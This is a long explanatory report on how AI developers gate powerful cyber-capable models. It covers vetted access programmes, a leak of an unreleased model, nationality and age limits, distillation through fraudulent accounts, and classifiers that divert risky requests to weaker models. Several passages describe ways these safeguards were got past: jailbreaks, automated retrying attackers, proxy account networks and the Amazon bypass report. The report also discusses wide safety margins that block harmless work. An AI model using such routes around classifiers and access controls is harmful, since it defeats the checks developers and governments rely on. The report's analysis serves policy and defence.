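Unapproved users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they were a handful of people in a private chat group, one of whom worked as a contractor for Anthropic. They worked out where the model was hosted by combining the contractor's access with leaked information about the company's past practices. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* noted that they had not needed a sophisticated attack.

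The group itself told Bloomberg about the access. It still had access to the model when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, at least two weeks after first getting it. The users reportedly spent the time building simple websites and did not attempt any cyberattacks. One also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

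The account of harmless use is only partly reassuring because it came from the people who had gained unauthorized access. Their harmless use may also have made them harder to catch, since misuse monitoring looks for signs of hacking and building a website produces none. A developer therefore has to watch for unfamiliar accounts and connections as well as dangerous requests.

David Lindner, a security executive at the firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access, so thousands of people probably did, and each new member made a leak more likely. His argument is sound, although the leak reportedly came through one of Anthropic's suppliers rather than any of those companies. The developer therefore has to trust its contractors as well as the organisations on its list.

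The risk of a leak grows with the number of approved organisations. Suppose each one has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* organisations, or about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, and real organisations differ greatly in how well they protect themselves. But to keep the overall risk steady while the list quadruples, the developer has to cut each organisation's risk to about a quarter of what it was.

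Several measures in Anthropic's October rules could reduce the risk per member, whether or not the April incident prompted them. The Red Team and Specialized tiers require phishing-resistant sign-in, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks. Each organisation can have at most 75 approved people in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier. An organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console and exceeds its cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

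Anthropic can directly enforce the cap and refuse to activate a workspace that still allows long-lived access keys. For other controls, such as background checks, it relies on applicants to attest that they are in place, so a careless organisation could pass if its compliance officer wrongly vouches for them.

### Google's Fairwind Program

In July 2026, Google had already reserved initial access to a specialised security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners. It published no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. On 2 September it launched the Fairwind Program, with more than 650 participating partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists the groups the program would admit first: governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies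 whose technology many others rely on.

At the end of that month, Google extended the approach to a general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon. Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Google was withholding the model from the public for now and giving it to trusted defenders through Fairwind. Zorz (2026) added in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these defenders would get the model without its cyber guardrails, and that developers, businesses and consumers would get access later.

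The conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* resemble those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google checks an applicant's security history and ethical record. A member may give access only to its internal security teams, must track which employees use the model, and may not share or sell access. OpenAI and Anthropic keep some filters on for approved users, which still hinder a rogue employee. Google turns its cyber guardrails off, so it depends more on choosing the right members and on those members monitoring their own staff.

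### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's list

The US government helped decide who could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI announced on 26 June 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had individually approved roughly 20 partners, and Fortune (2026) also described the first users as government-approved. OpenAI's system card for the model uses softer language, describing a limited preview, held at the government's request, for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording leaves open the possibility that OpenAI made the final decision on who took part, which a requirement for government approval would rule out.

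OpenAI's own tests would not obviously have led to such a short list. The company has two relevant safety thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. It treated Sol as High but said the model did not cross the Critical threshold. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a working attack by itself.

OpenAI gave two reasons for holding the model back anyway. The first was that President Trump had ordered federal agencies on 2 June to create a framework for vetting models before release, and OpenAI had agreed to a phased release until the framework existed. The second was that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. This is a reasonable point about testing, but it applies to every model, so it can't explain why OpenAI released this one to about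 20 partners.

OpenAI also warned that this kind of gated access should not become the default. It has since opened Sol to ordinary users with standard safeguards. The episode shows that a government's wishes, as well as a developer's safety standards, can determine how narrowly a model is released.

### Who gets in

Vetting gives a few AI companies influence over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets the companies keep selling their most dangerous models while limiting who can misuse them. The companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer vetting users to withholding a model, and perhaps to prefer large customers.

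The published member lists do little to dispel the suspicion that these programmes favour large organisations. Glasswing includes technology companies, and OpenAI's programme includes Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. But size was not the only factor, since Glasswing initially left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US body responsible for protecting critical systems.

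Even fair rules can favour large organisations, because paperwork is a proportionally greater burden for small ones. A company's in-house testers can support an application to Anthropic's Red Team tier with a recognised security certificate or the cybersecurity section of an annual report. A testing firm can use a single proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and recent evidence of client work. A new firm with one highly skilled tester would therefore first have to earn a credit or another accepted proof. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers, and applicants to Fairwind must apply through a Google Cloud account team.

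The companies reply that defenders need a head start, and that access should go first to those whose work protects the most people. Flynn calls this head start an "adaptation window" in which defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers have similar tools. The argument is strongest for companies that make widely used software. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, users who would never pass the vetting, such as a village dentist, get the repair too. The argument is weaker for a bank that uses the model mainly to secure its own systems, since its smaller competitors gain little.

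A small organisation, such as a dental practice, has to install a repair before someone exploits the flaw. Attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw, and Anthropic's researchers tested how fast Mythos Preview could exploit that information. Axios reported that the model produced its first proof-of-concept attack on a flaw in the core of Windows within 31 minutes. It also used 18 Firefox patches to build eight attacks that could run code on a victim's machine. Once criminals have comparable models, a small organisation that takes weeks to update its software could be in more danger because a larger organisation found the flaw first.

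Anthropic has said that about 200 organisations is far too few. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. To reach more of them, it has since August offered business customers scans in which Mythos 5 lists flaws in their code and suggests repairs, but these customers cannot prompt the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. In October, the company began offering free scans to open-source projects. The Defense tier now accepts individuals, and Anthropic aims to answer their applications within two days.

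It is hard to judge how fairly these programmes choose their members. The companies announce how many they admit, or hope to admit, but none appears to have published how many applied, how many it refused or why. Those figures would show whether small defenders are refused more often than large ones. The number of refusals would not show how many criminals the vetting had stopped, since a refused applicant may be honest but have poor paperwork.

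Geography is one of the few patterns outsiders can see in who gets access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from countries friendly to the United States, including Australia, France, India, Japan and South Korea.

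## Excluding users by nationality, country or age

A developer can exclude a group, such as people under 18 or residents of a particular country, and let everyone else use the model. This keeps far more honest users than vetted access, which admits only people the developer has approved, and it spares them an application. However, the developer has to identify the people it wants to bar, and they have a reason to hide. A vetting programme can reject anyone who sends no proof of identity, but a user who gives a chatbot a false birth date gets in unless the developer notices.

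### Signals and their errors

A developer usually has to infer a user's nationality, country or age from indirect signals. Each signal wrongly admits some users and wrongly excludes others.

| Signal | Whom it misses | Whom it wrongly bars |
|---|---|---|
| Stated birth date or country | Anyone who lies | Very few people, such as those who mistype |
| Network location | Users who route their traffic through an allowed country | Travellers, and staff whose employer routes traffic abroad |
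| Payment details | Users with someone else's card, and customers of a reseller | Emigrants who still use a bank in their old country |
| Identity document or selfie | Users with a borrowed or forged document, and teenagers who look older | Adults who have no papers or look young |
| Behaviour | New accounts with little history, and users who imitate the permitted group | Unusual but permitted users, such as a teacher who asks about homework all evening |

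The signals also measure different things. A network address gives a rough location but doesn't indicate citizenship, since a Canadian in Boston may share one with her American colleague. A payment card shows where the issuing bank is. Of the signals in the table, only a document can establish nationality, and users are least willing to provide it.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of chatbots' age limits, notes the same tension for age. More intrusive checks give better assurance, while children often lie when a website just asks how old they are. One emerging alternative is a reusable age token. The user proves their age once on their own device, which then sends each service only a flag such as "over 18". The user no longer has to show a passport to every chatbot company, but a child using a parent's unlocked phone might pass as an adult.

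### The nationality order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government had learned of a report that described a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

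The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not target. Its other models stayed available. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, after a suspension of almost three weeks.

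A better sign-up form would not have solved the problem, because many requests do not come from a person logged in to Anthropic's website. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses, the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that requests also come through the API, from software that other companies have built on the model, or from autonomous agents. A foreign contractor might use the model through an American employer's coding tool without having an Anthropic account. Under US export rules, giving that contractor access can count as an export even if the contractor never leaves the United States. The firm advised businesses to trace which of their tools could call the two models and which foreign staff could reach them.

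With several months' notice, Anthropic might have collected documents from individuals and made business customers vouch for their staff. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a developer cannot impose a nationality limit overnight, but weaker evidence that such a limit could never work. The first step in restoring access relied on approving named organisations, a form of vetted access, rather than on detecting foreigners.

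Nationality was a poor proxy for the risk, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Kahn (2026) reported other objections in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" because it barred even the British from the best American models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, recalled that US attempts to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s had mostly failed. But he had little sympathy for Anthropic, arguing that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

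### Country blocks and fraudulent accounts

A developer can block a country more easily than a nationality because a network address suggests where a user is. Blocking a country works less well against an organisation that can operate from elsewhere. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Such a subsidiary in Singapore can have a Singaporean address, bank and office, so the developer has to find out who owns it.

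Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) shows how much access a determined company can gain despite country restrictions. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, which is common and legitimate when developers use their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which produced more than 16 million exchanges in total. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

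The laboratories bought access from proxy services, which open accounts in large numbers and resell access to them. The services spread traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

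The company responded by improving its detection tools, sharing evidence with other developers and tightening checks on the accounts that fraudsters most often exploited, such as those for education and start-ups. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a later, larger campaign. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The accounts produced more than 28.8 million exchanges, or an average of about 26 a day each. A busy programmer could easily match that rate, so a cap on individual use would have done little to stop the campaign.

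These are accusations by a competitor that also favours strict export controls, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Similarly, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

Anthropic's figures are not enough to calculate a leak rate, which is the share of the targeted harm that still gets past a restriction. They include only the accounts that Anthropic caught, and nobody knows how many people in China gave up when they met the block. The growth between February and June may partly reflect better detection. But the Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic announced its new measures, so those measures did not keep out a well-funded company. Distillation requires millions of exchanges, which leave a pattern, but someone who wants one dangerous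 answer needs only one account, which a reseller can supply.

### Age limits at Character.AI and OpenAI

Developers usually adopt age limits because of a model's behaviour. Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, faced several lawsuits over harm to young users, including at least one connected to a teenager's suicide. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company first limited minors to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit until the ban. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters.

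At first the company judged age partly by the type of character a user chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The company also announced a new age-checking system. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a good first step but told Fortune that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy. She worried about children who had become emotionally dependent on a character and would suddenly lose it, and she objected that the ban left in place the features that encourage dependence, which affect adults too.

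Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026, after eSafety demanded information from it. Chub AI, a similar service that received the same demand, instead blocked Australia entirely. Adults there lost access too, much as Americans lost access to Fable 5.

OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but tries to give them a more restricted version. Teenagers who state their true age at sign-up get it automatically. For everyone else, OpenAI began rolling out an age prediction model in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the model uses the account's age, the times of day its owner is active, their usage over time and their stated age. If the result is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections, which reduce exposure to material such as gore and sexual role play. Adults given these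 protections by mistake can restore full access by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-checking company.

OpenAI gave no error rates in that announcement, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* repeats that figure and gives an estimate of 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. The errors mattered more because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic text chats. It postponed the launch indefinitely in March, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

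ChatGPT's age detection also misclassified some adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were stuck in the teenage version and felt that proving their age would invade their privacy. These complaints don't show how common the problem is.

### A worked example with one million users

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users under 18 and 900,000 adult users. This 10% share of minors is roughly ChatGPT's, if the estimate of 100 million minors is right and the service has a little over a billion weekly users. If age prediction misses 12% of the minors, 12,000 of them get the adult version and 88,000 get the restricted one. The rate at which OpenAI mistakes adults for minors is unknown, so the table uses three invented values.

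| Share of adults misjudged | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults among all restricted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| 10% | 12,000 | 90,000 | 51% |

Adults far outnumber minors, so even a small error rate restricts many adults. At an error rate of 10%, most people in the teenage version would be adults. The developer can require stronger evidence before it restricts anyone, but it will then miss more minors.

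An appeal process helps wrongly restricted adults but also gives minors another way to get the adult version. In the middle row, if four-fifths of the wrongly restricted adults verify their age, only 9,000 remain restricted. If 5% of the 88,000 restricted minors also pass the check, perhaps by using an older sibling's face, another 4,400 get the adult version, for a total of 16,400 minors.

The balance is far worse when the excluded group is rare. If only 1,000 of the million users belonged to it, a system that missed 12% of them and misjudged 5% of everyone else would correctly restrict 880 people and wrongly restrict 49,950, or about 57 wrong restrictions for each correct one. A developer looking for a few thousand fraudulent accounts among millions therefore needs signals, such as a shared payment card, that are much more accurate than behaviour alone.

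An average can also hide how the system performs against people who lie about their age. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 minors gave their true age and the system restricted all 80,000. The 12,000 it missed would be 60% of the 20,000 who lied.

### Whether minors still get through

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which added learning features and rules against romantic language. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that the service would apply to every user the company could identify as under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American organisation Common Sense Media, then tested what happened to teenagers who had registered as adults.

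Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that over a week, the institute's testers used adult accounts to send about 1,000 prompts that suggested a much younger user, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenage version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in a reply that began "At 13", but the accounts remained classified as adult.

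The test does not yield an error rate, because the testers were imitating teenagers and all used accounts with an adult's birth date. A week may also be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term habits. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says predictions can change over time and later move an account to the teenage version. Fowler replies that seven days is a long time for a child to go without the protections. His point is especially strong for the accounts on which testers stated an age, since the system did not need a long history to act on that.

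*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* found a similar gap at other companies. Between December 2025 and January 2026, its researchers ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. They wrote prompts in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, including spelling mistakes, and asked each chatbot to guess the user's age. When the prompts stated an age, birthday or school year, the chatbots were right 93–99% of the time. When the prompts contained only hints, such as a favourite television programme, accuracy began at 19% and rose to 42% as the conversation went on.

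None of the five chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child, although all the companies' policies barred under-13s, except that Google allowed accounts supervised by a parent. Some chatbots' replies denied that the user was a child but used emojis and childish slang. The researchers used invented children and tested the chatbots' own guesses, not any separate age prediction model. The results still suggest that the companies could, with little effort, catch many children who don't hide their age by acting on what they write. The researchers built a demonstration chatbot that does this, though it would not stop a teenager who knows to keep quiet about their age.

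Detecting a minor helps only if the restricted version is safer. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an unacceptable risk for all under-18s. The institute ran the same prompts on teenagers' accounts before and after the August launch. When its clinical reviewers thought a prompt warranted a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role play. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

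US law gives companies a reason not to check users' ages. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a general online service collects data from a child under 13, but only if the company has "actual knowledge" of the child's age. A company that never checks can more easily claim it didn't know, though some state laws also cover companies that deliberately disregard a user's age. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to establish whether its users are children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If the states win, companies that don't check ages will face more legal risk, and adults can expect more requests for a selfie or an identity card. OpenAI has called such checks "a privacy compromise for adults"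 but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

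## Sending risky requests to a weaker model

With a fallback, a developer can let everyone use its best model but send only the risky requests to a less capable one. If a student asks for help with an essay and then for help breaking into a server, the best model answers the first request and the weaker model handles the second. This restricts what people can do with the best model without restricting who can use it, so nobody has to go through vetting or an age check.

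### From request to fallback

Anthropic built Claude Fable 5, the public model it released in June 2026, around this method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage protection against hacking. The first stage, a small detector called a probe, reads the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe can screen all traffic with little extra computation. It passes anything suspicious to the second stage, a classifier that is also a language model. The system combines the results of both stages to decide whether to stop Fable 5 from answering.

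Anthropic's own apps automatically send a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and show the user a notice naming the model that answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a refusal with a category attached, but the customer's developer can arrange in advance for a weaker model to answer instead.

To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and added variations that imitate jailbreaks, including attacks written by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considered these the most likely route to widespread abuse. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, distillation, and work on building advanced AI models. Two days after launch, Anthropic revised the classifier for AI development so that it also triggers a fallback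 to an Opus model.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic gave Fable 5, with all the classifiers on, to the public and Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the members of Project Glasswing. It also planned a version for selected biomedical researchers with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic can switch them on or off for particular customers and subjects without training anything new. It kept this design in its November models, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

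The model had not clearly crossed Anthropic's highest risk thresholds. In hacking, the company placed it in the lower of two risk tiers. In biology, it judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams used the model to design a defence against a crop disease, and two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic added the new classifiers anyway, so it was acting on doubt about its capability evaluations.

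A fallback reduces risk only if the second model is much worse at the dangerous task. Anthropic's tests of the two models without the new safeguards show that the gap varies greatly:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known software flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw that crashes a program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Progress towards a full attack on part of the Chrome browser | 78% | 40% |
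| Build a working attack from known Firefox crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so the last row overstates how easily either model could attack a real user. Still, when the classifiers divert a criminal's requests to Opus 4.8, the criminal loses a great deal of help with writing attacks but far less with finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is roughly true of the Firefox attacks but not of the tasks in the first two rows.

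Even with a perfect classifier, the public could still get whatever hacking help Opus 4.8 already gave. Anthropic claims only that Fable 5 offers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does.

The classifiers work well when nobody is trying to fool them. In the Chrome test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns (steps in the task), so the stronger model can do some of the work before the weaker one takes over.

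Determined attackers did somewhat better. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could make up to 400 attempts at steering a model through a short hacking task, going back and retrying whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's usual safeguards. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes complete several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably complete a long one.

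The launch announcement also cited more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks without a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. The system card shows that this figure comes from a public competition against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Participants in a smaller private competition attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded. But they could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

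### The safety margin

A classifier needs a threshold for blocking requests, and many security requests, such as a search for vulnerabilities, are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. Anthropic's classifiers block these ambiguous requests along with the harmful ones. They also block a band of probably harmless requests, which the company calls a safety margin, so only requests that look clearly safe get through.

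Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says the margin reduces the number of harmful requests that the classifiers miss and protects against small jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets a user slightly past the line usually unlocks something in the margin, such as ordinary debugging, rather than the dangerous material.

Third, Anthropic wanted to release the model soon, so it accepted imprecise filters. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Penn, a product executive at the company, acknowledged to Fortune that the filters would block some harmless requests at first.

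The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic diverted most requests of any kind. In one of its tests, the model could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to. Gene therapy uses such viruses to carry treatments into cells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so a narrow filter seemed inadequate. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company thought it could be more selective, and it cut biology blocks by about 85%.

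Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this includes correct fallbacks, so it is not a false-positive rate. The figure is also a share of sessions rather than requests, so a session with one of fifty requests diverted counts the same as one with all fifty diverted.

The average also hides large differences between users. Professional software developers can expect far more interruptions than people who write letters. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of technical work at a computer's command line, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through.

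*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this tradeoff. It argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without safeguards, so the public's realistic alternative was Opus 4.8 for every request. Compared with that, having the better model 95% of the time is a good outcome. The argument is convincing for most customers, but much less so for a virologist who, in June, got Opus 4.8 for nearly everything that mattered to her work.

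### Why most flags are wrong

The earlier example of age checks showed how badly a detector performs when the people it is meant to find are rare. Detectors for risky requests have the same problem. The following figures are hypothetical.

Out of one million requests, 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 99% of these and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 99 harmful requests, misses one, and diverts about 5,000 harmless ones. About 2% of the flagged requests are harmful.

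In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests caught and *f* the share of harmless requests flagged, then

share of flags that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c*. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the 2% share of flags that are correct. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut false positives from 0.5% to about 0.01% of harmless requests.

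A wider safety margin pushes *c* and *f* up together. The next table uses invented rates for three settings of the same classifier.

| Margin | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests diverted | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Medium | 95% | 0.2% | 5 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Wide | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | 5,000 | 2% |

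Widening the margin from narrow to medium stops five more harmful requests and diverts 1,000 more harmless ones, or 200 harmless requests for each harmful one stopped. Widening it from medium to wide stops four more and diverts another 3,000, or 750 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. Few people would object to 750 weaker answers if they prevented serious help with a biological weapon, but many would if they only prevented help with a nuisance program that any search engine can find.

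How wide the margin should be also depends on what a user loses to a false flag. A refusal leaves an honest user with nothing, while a fallback gives them an answer from what was the company's best public model a few weeks earlier. A developer that uses a fallback can therefore tolerate more false positives, and set a wider margin, than one that refuses.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI had rerouted requests four months before Fable 5. Its February 2026 coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and added automated monitors that sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a "very small portion" of traffic but gave no figure. According to Fortune (2026), it also initially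 withheld full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

Anthropic's fallback applied to the flagged conversation, while OpenAI began largely with checks on whole accounts. A restriction meant for risky requests could therefore block a user's access to GPT-5.3-Codex, which the user could regain by joining the company's trusted access programme. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme would not suit everyone and planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

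Checking whole accounts is risky because of the same base rates. If 98% of flags are wrong, one flag is poor grounds for restricting anybody. Repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier's errors cluster on particular accounts. A security researcher sends suspicious-looking requests all day, so the tenth flag on her account adds little evidence to the first. If errors were independent, two flags in a row would make it about 80% likely that a user was an attacker, assuming the same error rates as before and that one user in 10,000 is an attacker who sends only harmful requests.

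Some of OpenAI's customers also did not know they were getting the older model. When the company published its explanation, only a test version of one of its coding tools displayed a notice, and the company promised notices elsewhere within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" locking people out. We cannot tell the error rate from such complaints, but silent rerouting makes errors hard to report because a programmer may assume the new model performs poorly.

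Notices also have a drawback, because they let an attacker see which requests tripped the classifier and adjust the next one, much as Anthropic's automated attacker did. Both companies have still chosen to inform users, which seems right when nearly everyone who sees the notice is honest.

OpenAI can respond more severely to suspicious activity when customers use its newer security models through the API. If the activity exceeds a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and the customer's software then receives an error instead of an answer from another model. This can cut off an entire organisation. If the organisation has given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can instead cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and human review.

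### The Amazon report

Three days after Fable 5's release, a report by researchers at Amazon led to the government order that made Anthropic suspend both models for all users. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took the report to officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning.

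Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the bypass had unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Their concern makes sense because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, so bypassing them might expose the most capable hacking model Anthropic had tested. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

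Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple, that other models could produce the same results and that the bypass exposed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. It later published tests showing that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The company concluded that the researchers had obtained routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

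Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had received help that every AI model should give defenders. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that she did not consider the finding a jailbreak.

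Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. He had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those that other public models pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

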